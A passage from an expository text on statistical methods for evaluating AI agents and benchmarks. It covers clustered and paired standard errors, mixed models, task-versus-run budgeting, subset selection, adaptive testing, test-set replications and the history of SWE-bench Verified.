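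The remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which Miller took over from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each task's score, adds up the differences within each family, and squares the sums:

variance for the class = (1/M²) × Σ over families (Σ over tasks in the family (sᵢ − s̄))²

Here sᵢ is the score on task i and s̄ is the average score. Within a family, positive and negative differences partly cancel before squaring if the results are unrelated, but add up if the results rise and fall together. Suppose 100 bugs come from 20 modules with five bugs each, and the agent fixes every bug in 14 modules and none in the other six. Its success rate is 70%, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.046. The clustered formula gives 0.10, which is what the ordinary formula would give for 20 bugs at the same success rate.

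Miller found that accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without computing it.

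Another method, called a *cluster bootstrap*, is to draw whole families at random from the data, with repeats allowed, recompute the success rate, and see how much it varies over many draws. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses this method to re-analyze a mathematics test that generates many questions from each template. It repeats the draw 2,000 times, treating each template as a family because results for the same template are not independent.

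Unlike the families, the software company's three strata cover all its tickets. A new sample would contain the same three kinds of bug, so differences between the strata add nothing to the error. Each stratum contributes only its own sampling variance, multiplied by the square of its weight. With 50 tickets per stratum and one run each, the standard error of the 72% estimate is 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 66% to 78%. But if the company meant to apply the result to modules it hadn't tested, the tested modules would be a sample.

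The same reasoning also applies to groups of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu treat the group of tasks in one business setting, such as retail or insurance, as a unit that an evaluator can average over in turn. Their data come from a benchmark with about 500 tasks in five such settings. That is a decent sample for a claim about those five settings, but an evaluator making a claim about business settings in general has a sample of only five. More tasks from the same settings would not make that sample any larger.

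### Comparing two models

A company choosing between models cares more about the difference in their success rates than about either rate. Suppose one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and a newer one solves 76 of the same 100. If the company treats the two results as independent, the six-point difference has a standard error of 6.3 points and could easily be noise.

The two models' results are related because both models faced the same tasks. If the sample happened to include many hard tasks, both scores fell, and this shared drop cancels when the company subtracts one score from the other. Miller therefore recommends a *paired* comparison, in which the evaluator computes the difference on each task and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose the newer model solves seven tasks that the older model fails, the older model solves one that the newer model fails, and the two have the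 same result on the other 92. The standard error of the difference is then 2.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 11.4 points in favour of the newer model.

In general, pairing subtracts 2 Cov(x, y)/M from the variance of the difference, where x and y are the two models' success probabilities on a task and Cov is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The more the two models' hard tasks overlap, the larger the reduction. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it needs no additional runs. It does need each model's result on every task, which published leaderboards often leave out.

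Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training. On 104 banking support tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. If the two results were independent, the gain of 14.5 points would have a standard error of 4.5 points. Their table gives a paired standard error of 1.2 points. This seems too small for a claim about the whole class, because 69 tasks improved while 28 got worse, and changes that uneven suggest a standard error nearer two points. They may have counted only the random variation between runs of the same task. The gain is far too large to be noise with either paired standard error, but a company whose customers send requests like the 28 that got worse might still prefer the old version.

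A paired comparison doesn't always separate two models. Zhou and colleagues ranked their models by success rate and used a paired bootstrap to compare each with the next. Of the 15 pairs, 12 were too close to separate at the 95% level, including GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. With intervals from pooled runs, the same leaderboard would have shown differences that the data couldn't support.

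### Small test sets

The interval from 0.6 to 11.4 points depends on only eight tasks, the ones where the two models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as seven to one would come up 7% of the time. By the usual 5% standard the lead isn't significant, even though the interval excludes zero. The formula went wrong because it assumes a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies only for averages of many independent results, and eight disagreements are too few.

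*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that methods based on this theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but not the smaller, specialized ones that are now common. Its full title advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. In small tests, the paper argues, such methods usually underestimate uncertainty dramatically. In the extreme case, an agent succeeds on all 20 tasks in a test. The textbook formula then gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes don't rule out failure on other tasks.

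Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods that are just as easy to apply. One well-known alternative to the textbook interval is the Wilson interval, from 1927. The textbook formula computes the standard error from the observed success rate, whereas Wilson's method computes it for each possible true rate and keeps the rates that are compatible with the observed result. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

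The textbook interval can be inaccurate even in larger tests when success rates are low. At launch, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed six of 240 projects (2.5%). The textbook interval runs from 0.5% to 4.5%, and the Wilson interval from 1.2% to 5.3%. A company using the textbook formula to estimate how much freelance work the agent might take over would get too low a range. Wilson's method doesn't correct for task families or pooled runs, so it suits independent tasks with one run each.

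### NIST's mixed model

The methods so far use one model's average, or the difference between two. NIST recommends fitting a single statistical model to every run by every AI system, and calls this a *generalized linear mixed model*. The input is a table with one row per run, which records the system, the task and whether the run succeeded. A basic version, simpler than the one that Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use for agents, is

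log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the chance that a given system succeeds on a given task, a is a number for the system's ability, and b is a number for how easy the task is. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Ability and easiness can add up to any number, positive or negative, and the logarithm turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 corresponds to 50%, a sum of 1 to 73% and a sum of 3 to 95%.

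The model is "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects, as in the psychologists' studies of words. Each system's a is fixed because the evaluator chose those systems and wants to know about them in particular. The model treats each task's easiness b as a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and σ is estimated from the data. This allows the model to account for tasks that nobody tested.

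The evaluator calculates generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole bell curve of task difficulty. If a = 1 and σ = 2, a system succeeds on 73% of runs at a task of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is about 65%, because an easier task can raise its success rate by at most 27 points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 73.

This method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the class, as before, and that runs on the same task are independent too. It also assumes that easiness follows a bell curve and that a task that is hard for one system is hard for the others. An evaluator can relax the last assumption by adding a term for each combination of system and task. The bell curve is harder to defend for systems like agent A, whose success probabilities are all 0 or 1, because the odds are then zero or infinite. NIST says that the method gives correct results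 when the model is "well specified", and that fitting the model provides some ways to check the assumptions.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual general knowledge). In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar success rates but different error bars. For benchmark accuracy, the textbook formula gave much wider intervals than a method that measured the variation between repeated runs directly. For generalized accuracy, the textbook intervals were valid but the widest, those from repeated runs were narrower, and the mixed model's were the narrowest. The mixed model is more precise because it makes extra assumptions, so evaluators should trust its intervals only as much as they trust those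 assumptions.

NIST also points out that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The higher-scoring model would then very probably win again on the same questions, but the data don't rule out the other model winning on a new set of similar questions. A buyer who chooses the higher-scoring model for its benchmark accuracy may be paying for an advantage limited to the benchmark's questions.

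The statistical model also estimates each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 AI models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the AI models, so an evaluator would gain little by using such labels to define strata. The statistical model has much the same form as psychologists' item response models, which evaluators also use to choose tasks for shorter tests.

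Finally, the statistical model separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. The AI models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether a logical argument is valid. On the penguin problems, they were more consistent from run to run, but their success rates differed more between questions, so an evaluator who wants a better estimate for such problems should write more questions. Extra runs would help more on the fallacies than on the penguin problems.

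Other researchers have found that mixed models work well when data are patchy. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares several methods and finds that ignoring the grouping of results can produce spurious differences between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied considerably with the amount and kind of data. On a test of agents, a mixed model's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to such changes. The software is part of HiBayES, a free package based on a framework that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed at the UK AI Security Institute and described in *HiBayES*.

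Evaluators sample prompts and harnesses as well as tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the wording of the prompt as a random draw, so that the result covers other prompts the evaluator might have written. Hardy and colleagues treated harnesses similarly in an analysis of 22 agent benchmarks. They computed a reliability score between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Rankings of models in particular harnesses had a reliability of 0.94 or more. For rankings of models alone, across harnesses, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. The benchmarks in their main dataset had used only two or three harnesses each. Uncertainty across harnesses matters a great deal to a company that picks the winning model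 from a leaderboard and puts it in its own harness, but not to one that tests the agent it is going to use.

### Results that vary more than coin tosses

All the formulas above treat runs at one task as independent tosses of the same coin. Several studies from 2026 have found more variation than that. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, looked at results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. They started from a model like NIST's, with an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task, and then let the success probability for each combination of agent and task vary around the predicted value p. A number κ controls how tightly it clusters around p, and the variance of the success rate over N runs becomes

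p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)/(κ + 1))

With a very large κ, this is the ordinary coin-toss formula. With κ = 4 and ten runs, the variance is 2.8 times as large, so the ten runs give about as much information about p as three or four independent runs. Buran and Čadek found that the extended model fitted both datasets much better. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which affects any comparison between two agents with similar scores.

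*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws in software, shows the same pattern. It compared statistical models by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. The extended model scored 155 points higher than the plain one on a logarithmic scale, more than seven times the standard error of 21.

The two possible explanations have different consequences. One is that an agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task in ways that its general ability and the task's general difficulty don't predict. For example, it might know one software library especially well. The formula for the class at the start of this section already accounts for this, because it allows each task its own success probability without predicting it. Only evaluators who rely solely on a model of ability and difficulty would understate the error.

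The other explanation is that runs share a cause, such as a website that was down for an afternoon or a change on the model provider's servers. This is more troublesome because ten runs during an outage are closer to one observation than to ten, so even the error bar for the test set is too small. Zhou and colleagues list caching and drift on providers' servers as problems that would invalidate their analysis, and they couldn't check for drift because they submitted all five runs of a problem in one batch. A better fit for the extended model doesn't show which explanation is right. An evaluator can find out more by spreading the runs over several days and checking whether results from the same day resemble each other more than results from different days.

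### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

If tasks cost nothing to prepare, an evaluator who wants generalized accuracy should run each task once and use as many tasks as she can afford. A run on a new task reduces the error from chance both in which tasks are picked and in how each run goes, while a second run on an old task reduces only the latter. But good tasks are usually expensive to prepare, because someone has to recreate the starting state, write the grader and check that the task is solvable. This can cost far more than a run.

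Let c be the cost of preparing a task and r the cost of a run. The total cost is M × (c + N × r). Zhou and colleagues show that, for a given budget, the variance for the class is smallest when

N = √( (w / τ²) × (c / r) )

The best number of runs per task is therefore higher when results vary a lot between runs and when tasks are expensive. On the LeetCode problems, a second run is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs per problem would be best only if a problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

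The evaluator can estimate w and τ² from a small pilot with two runs per task. She estimates the within-task variance w as half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. To estimate τ², she takes the variance of the tasks' observed success rates and subtracts w/2, the part due to random variation between runs. Suppose she runs 60 tickets twice, and the agent succeeds both times on 39, fails both times on 12 and succeeds once on 9. Then her estimates are 0.075 for w and about 0.127 for τ². If a ticket costs $40 to prepare and a run costs $4, the formula gives 2.4 runs per ticket.

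She doesn't need to find the exact best number of runs per ticket. With $6,000 to spend, she can afford 125 tickets with two runs each or 115 with three, and the standard error is 3.6 points either way. One run each on 136 tickets gives 3.8 or 3.9 points, and five runs each on 100 tickets gives 3.8. The standard error is noticeably larger, at 4.2 points, with ten runs each on 75 tickets. Zhou and colleagues also found that the standard error in their data changed little with the number of runs per task. They concluded that the main reason to run a task two or three times is to measure the two variances, which can't be separated with only one run per task.

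The evaluator should start with two or three runs per task on part of the sample, estimate the variance between tasks and between runs of the same task, and use most of the remaining budget for new tasks. If the tasks come in families, she should add new families before adding tasks to the ones she has. If she only wants to know how the agent does on a fixed list, such as a team's regression tests, she has no tasks to add and should keep adding runs until the error bar is as narrow as she needs.

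## Choosing a small subset to stand in for a full test set

The price of agent runs limits how many tasks an evaluator can use. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one pass over 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified costs a median of $163 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many agents on the same benchmarks. The most expensive pass cost $1,600. At the median price per task, one pass over all 500 tasks would cost about $1,600. A developer retesting an agent after every change can't pay that each time. Evaluators therefore look for a *selected subset*, a smaller list of tasks whose results can stand in for those of the whole test set.

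Using a subset adds a step to the inference, because the evaluator must estimate accuracy on the full test set before treating that set as a sample of the task class. Evaluators can choose the subset at random, pick tasks whose results predict the results on many others, use a statistical model of task difficulty, or keep only tasks of medium difficulty.

### Drawing the subset at random

Suppose an agent would solve 350 of the 500 tasks in a test set, or 70%, and the evaluator draws 100 of the 500 at random. Averaged over all possible draws, the success rate on the subset is exactly 70%. Its standard error as an estimate of the full score is

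√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) × √((500 − 100) / (500 − 1)) = 0.041

The second square root shrinks the error because the evaluator has already tested a fifth of the set, and it reaches zero when the subset includes every task. Without it, the standard error is 4.6 points. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of the task class, a random subset of them is too, so 4.6 points is the correct standard error for generalized accuracy across the whole class.

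The random choice of tasks affects all systems at once, so if the 100 tasks happen to be easy, almost every system scores too high. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that testing more systems doesn't average this error away. If the results of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the error they share has a standard deviation of about √ρ times the standard error for one system. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 2.9 points in the example, however many systems the evaluator tests. The shared error does less harm to rankings because it cancels in paired comparisons.

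### Anchor points

*Anchor points* are tasks whose results predict the results on many others. To find them, an evaluator needs results from systems that have already attempted the full test set. She groups tasks on which the same systems tend to succeed, picks a central task from each group as its anchor, and weights it by the size of the group. Suppose there are three groups, with 250, 150 and 100 tasks. If a new agent solves only the anchor of the largest group, its estimated success rate is 250 out of 500, or 50%, compared with about 33% if the anchors were weighted equally.

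Vivek and colleagues introduced the method for multiple-choice tests, where they could compare the probabilities that models gave to the correct answers. An agent run produces no such probability, but *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to plain successes and failures.

Some groups of tasks may exist only by coincidence. Five earlier systems can produce only 32 patterns of success and failure on a task, so among 500 tasks many will share a pattern without having anything else in common. Results from more systems reduce this problem, but a new system with unusual strengths may still not fit the old groups. Polo and colleagues found that anchors chosen from past successes and failures worked less well for 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance.

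Larger subsets don't necessarily fix this either. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) chose 1,000 anchor points, each representing a group of questions, from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects. Nearly half of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of the questions. A lucky answer to the anchor of a large group can therefore change the estimate a lot.

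### Item response models

In education, *item response models* let examiners compare students on a common scale of ability. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each system one number for its ability and each task one number for its difficulty:

probability of success = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the basic mixed model with difficulty in place of easiness, but here the evaluator wants to know the difficulty of each particular task.

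Suppose a test set has 500 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and a developer wants to compare two versions of an agent with abilities of 1 and 1.5:

| Task difficulty | Tasks in the full set | Older version succeeds | Newer version succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 300 | 95% | 97% | 2 points |
| 1 (middling) | 100 | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 4 (hard) | 100 | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

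Tasks of medium difficulty separate the two versions best, because the older version has about an even chance of passing each one. Both versions pass nearly all the easy tasks and fail nearly all the hard ones.

Under the model, the information one run gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Information is the square of the rate at which p rises with ability, divided by the variance of a single result, and both the rate and the variance equal p(1 − p). The information is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so 100 runs on middling tasks measure the older version's ability as precisely as about 526 runs on easy ones.

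Polo and colleagues used a richer model to build tinyBenchmarks, a collection of small versions of popular tests. The model describes each system by several abilities, and each task by numbers for its difficulty and how much it depends on each ability. They grouped tasks with similar numbers, took the most central task from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. The subsets therefore include easy, middling and hard tasks.

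They also used the item response model to fill in the missing results. The evaluator estimates a new system's abilities from the tasks it attempted, predicts its chance of success on every other task, and averages the observed results with the predictions. This makes the estimate less noisy, but introduces a bias if the model is wrong. Polo and colleagues therefore combined it with the weighted score on the subset, giving the latter a weight of

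λ = b² / (v + b²)

where b is the typical bias of the model's estimate and v is the variance of the subset's score. If b is 3 points and the score's standard error is 5 points, the score gets a weight of 26%. If a larger subset cuts the standard error to 2 points, the weight rises to 69%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, this method used only 100 questions to estimate the full scores of newer models to within 2 points on average. For a model that scores 65%, an estimate from 100 randomly drawn questions would be off by nearly 4 points on average. But Polo and colleagues had full results for 395 models, which is more data than most agent benchmarks have, and they used three quarters of those models to select the questions and fit the item response model.

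### Keeping only tasks of middling difficulty

Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule for agent benchmarks: keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. Ndzomga justifies this with the p(1 − p) formula. On seven benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The smallest cut was on the airline part of τ-bench, from 50 tasks to 28, and the largest was on USACO, a set of programming competition problems, from 307 to 93.

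Ndzomga repeatedly held out some agents, used the others to choose a small subset of tasks, and compared how the held-out agents ranked on that subset with how they ranked on the full test set. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score.

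Scores were harder to predict than rankings. Ndzomga used a regression to predict full scores from results on a subset. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained an average of 90% of the variation between agents when a single agent was held out, but only 65% when the held-out agents all used a harness absent from the earlier data. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. A new harness can raise or lower every model's score without changing the order much.

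Random subsets of the same size averaged a rank correlation of 0.86 on the τ-bench airline tasks, compared with 0.94 for the middling tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, both averaged 0.98. The worst random draw on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, had a correlation of only 0.54, so Ndzomga considers random draws too erratic to use. However, this was the worst of 100 draws per testing method, while the middling rule produces only one subset from a given set of earlier results.

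The rule fails when a benchmark has too few tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four such tasks out of 65. The rule also needs earlier results. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must attempt the full set before the selection is usable, and about fifteen before it is stable. With fifteen agents and one run each, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so the rule will wrongly include or exclude some tasks.

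### How small a difference a subset can detect

A subset can have a high rank correlation with the full test set and still misorder systems with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues therefore measured how far apart two models' accuracies on the full test set must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. In each trial, they used 300 models to choose the subset and up to 50 others to test it. They sorted pairs of test models by the gap between their scores on the full test set, and checked how often the higher-scoring model also did better on the subset.

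On MMLU-Pro, over 100 trials, the smallest reliable differences in percentage points were:

| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 6.6 ± 0.9 | 4.4 ± 0.6 |
| Anchor points | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 0.9 |
| tinyBenchmarks selection | 5.2 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.6 |

Careful selection helped noticeably at 50 questions but only slightly at 100, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. By about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods on the three larger tests. The 80% standard is fairly lenient, since an evaluator comparing two models right at the limit still ranks them wrongly one time in five.

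Developers often compare models that are closer than this. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of pairs differed by at most 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and none of the methods could reliably rank pairs that close from 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods couldn't reliably rank pairs that differed by less than 2 points, and about a fifth of all pairs were that close.

Yauney and colleagues also found that, with 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, anchor points estimated individual scores less accurately than random draws but ranked pairs of models better. A subset can overstate every model's score by 5 points and still rank the models correctly, so a low ranking error is not evidence that a score on the subset is close to the full score.

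### Turning a ranking into a success rate

If the developer keeps only the 100 middling tasks, the older version of the agent scores 50% and the newer one 62%. On the full set of 500 tasks, they would score 68% and 72%. The subset ranks the two versions correctly, but it understates both success rates and triples the gap between them, from 4 percentage points to 12.

As with strata, reweighting can correct the success rate only if the subset contains tasks of every kind. The developer in this example has no results on easy or hard tasks to reweight, so she needs a statistical model to predict them. An observed success rate of 50% on tasks of difficulty 1 implies an ability of 1, and the item response formula then predicts 95% on the easy tasks and 5% on the hard ones. Averaging these rates over all 500 tasks gives the correct 68%.

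That prediction depends on assumptions about 400 tasks the agent never attempted. Suppose a third of the easy tasks require a tool that the agent's harness lacks. The agent fails those, and its true success rate on the full set falls to 49%. If the middling tasks don't require the tool, the prediction stays at 68%. Ndzomga recommends publishing rankings from the reduced set and, if scores are necessary, predicted full scores with confidence intervals. A company deciding what to delegate needs a success rate, so it also needs some results on easy and hard tasks to check the predictions.

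### Adaptive testing

A task that is moderately hard for one system may be trivial for another, so *adaptive testing* uses a system's results so far to choose its next task. The evaluator starts with a rough estimate of the system's ability, picks the task that would give the most information at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats. Strong systems soon get harder tasks than weak ones.

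*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this idea to language models with an item response model that also estimates each task's *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Tasks with high discrimination are more informative, especially when their difficulty is close to the model's ability. If a task has low discrimination, even some strong models fail it, which may mean the task is faulty.

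Adaptive testing needs tasks near the new system's ability, and a fixed collection may not have any. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) estimated task difficulties by running nine reference models 40 times each on every task, and then tested new models adaptively. If a new model fell outside the range of the reference models, a search program created tasks that the new model passed about half the time, for example by adding constraints to a writing request. The nine reference models then attempted these tasks so the new tasks could be placed on the existing difficulty scale.

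One of the tests measures whether a model keeps to a correct answer when a user pushes back. The adaptive version estimated the ability of Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, but its results on all 416 tasks gave 3.13, well above the strongest reference model at 2.18. On a task of difficulty 1.78, the lower estimate implies a 50% chance of success and the higher one 79%. Adding 50 new tasks to those from the adaptive test raised the estimate to 2.35, which was still too low. For models within the reference range, the average error of the adaptive estimates was at most about a quarter of a unit, which changes the predicted chance of success on a single task by up to 6 percentage points.

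An adaptive test measures a system's ability. The success rate during the test is almost meaningless because the evaluator keeps choosing tasks that the system passes about half the time. To get a success rate for a task class, the evaluator must use the estimated ability to predict how often the system would pass tasks that represent the class, given their difficulties. Tasks created to be at the limit of one model's ability don't represent the class.

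### When the models change

A task's estimated difficulty depends partly on which models were used to measure it. When Wang and colleagues removed one of their nine reference models and re-estimated the difficulties, most estimates changed by only about 0.1 units, but one in twenty changed by at least 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the test. A change of 0.5 can raise a predicted success rate from 50% to 62%. The typical changes were 2.5 to 3.6 times larger than chance alone would produce under the Rasch model.

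The subset works less well when ability improves a lot. In the example with 500 tasks, systems with abilities of 5 and 6 would score 98% and 99% on the medium-difficulty tasks, so their scores on the subset would barely differ. They would score 73% and 88% on the hard tasks the developer had discarded. Ndzomga found that the selected Terminal-Bench tasks became less useful over three and a half months as new agents arrived, and advises occasionally running the full set to detect this. Polo and colleagues recommend updating both the tasks and their difficulty estimates with results from newer models.

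### The case for random draws

An evaluator can draw a random subset without earlier results or assumptions about which tasks resemble each other. Unlike difficulty estimates, a random subset doesn't go out of date when new models appear. Its estimates are noisier than those from a well-chosen subset, but the errors average out to zero over many draws, and the evaluator can calculate their typical size.

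Ling and colleagues compared several methods on 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. On the agent benchmarks, estimates from a random tenth of the tasks differed from the full score by 5.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 for tinyBenchmarks and 7.8 for anchor points. With half of the tasks, the errors were 1.8, 2.3 and 5.3 points, respectively. The error for anchor points fell much more slowly as the subset grew, which suggests a bias that a larger subset doesn't remove. The more elaborate methods were at a disadvantage, though, because they had results from only five earlier models, and Ling and colleagues found that such methods improve with more data.

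Whether random draws beat other selection methods also depends on how similar the new models are to the earlier ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), random draws do significantly worse than the best selection methods when the two groups are similar. When the earlier models come from the bottom 50% or 70% and the new ones from the top 30%, random draws beat every method except one, which itself relies on random sampling and whose results overlap with those of random draws. Evaluators who test the latest frontier systems usually face the second situation.

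A single random draw can still be unrepresentative. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk with a method called BestRand. They run five earlier models on a random pool of tasks four times as large as the subset they want, draw 128 possible subsets from the pool, and keep the one where the models' success rates are closest to their rates on the whole pool. When the subset was a fifth of the tasks in the agent benchmarks, this cut the average error from 3.65 points to 3.14. Choosing 20 tasks takes 400 runs by the earlier models, so the method is worthwhile only if the evaluator already has those results or will use the subset for many new systems.

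The software company can use different subsets for different decisions. While improving the agent, it can compare versions on tickets that earlier versions sometimes solved and sometimes failed. When it needs a success rate to decide which bugs to hand over to the agent, it should draw tickets at random from each stratum of its log, including the kinds the agent nearly always fixes and the kinds it almost never does.

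## What happens when new tasks are drawn

The standard errors for generalized accuracy assume that the test tasks behave like random draws from the class. An evaluator can check this by collecting new tasks in the same way as the old ones, giving them to the same systems, and comparing the two success rates. If the assumption holds, the rates should agree to within sampling error.

### Rebuilt test sets

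*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, 2019) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photos into 1,000 categories. They collected 10,000 new photos, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, and Recht and colleagues concluded that these were a little harder. The drop probably didn't come from researchers tuning their models to the old photos over years of competition, because then the models with the highest old scores should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the others.

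Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to how Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of the two sets. Recht and colleagues had shown each photo to a small group of crowd workers and chosen new photos whose labels drew about the same rate of agreement as the old ones. With so few workers per photo, some hard photos got a high agreement rate by luck and entered the new set. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues had tried hard to repeat the original procedure but had still drawn from a somewhat different population.

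Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) did a similar experiment with GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They hired people to write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI, and matched them to the old ones on measures such as the number of steps in the solution. Some families of language models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised GSM8K.

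### Four causes of a gap

A lower score on new tasks can come from chance, memorised answers, tuning to the old set, or a change in the mix of tasks.

Chance alone produces sizeable gaps between scores on old and new tasks. If an agent's generalized accuracy is 70% and an evaluator tests it once on each of 500 old and 500 new tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a drop of five points would not be very surprising. Larger test sets reduce this error but do not affect the other causes of a gap.

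Memorised answers raise an agent's success probability on tasks whose solutions were in its training data. Tuning can inflate a score even if no answers have leaked. Suppose a developer builds twenty equally good versions of an agent, and chance shifts each version's test score independently, with a standard deviation of one point. The developer will release the version with the highest score, which will be about 1.9 points above that version's true success rate on average. On new tasks, the released version will score at its true rate on average.

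A change in the task mix can lower the score even without memorised answers or tuning, just as the refund agent does worse at a shop with more disputes.

Comparing many systems helps tell these causes apart. A harder mix of tasks lowers almost every system's score, and usually people's scores too. Memorised answers help only the systems that saw them, so models trained before the old tasks were published should show no gap from memorisation. Tuning affects the systems whose developers used the old set to make decisions. Those developers' training data often contained the tasks too, so a new test set can't easily separate tuning from memorisation. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as whether a model can recite the old solutions.

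### How OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was discredited eighteen months after it became a new standard. It is derived from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and consists of issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, taken from the developers' fix.

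Many of these tasks were unfair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. From these, OpenAI selected 500, keeping as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

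OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Success rates rose within each band of difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from a shift towards quick fixes. But some of the discarded tasks must have been solvable. The third of tasks that were kept account for only about 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 percentage points, so if the 1,699 tasks were representative, it must have solved roughly 8% of the discarded ones. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict.

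The filter also changed the task class. Fewer than 10% of the remaining issues would take over an hour, compared with about 22% in the original, and three readers had found all of their descriptions clear enough. A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence of success on the vague tickets that a software company's customers also write.

### How the scores rose

In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that a 100-line Python agent had scored 65%. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

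Better harnesses explain part of the rise. On an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its harness. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits and reran key models. The new environments also omit project history from after the issue, because an agent could look up the human solution there.

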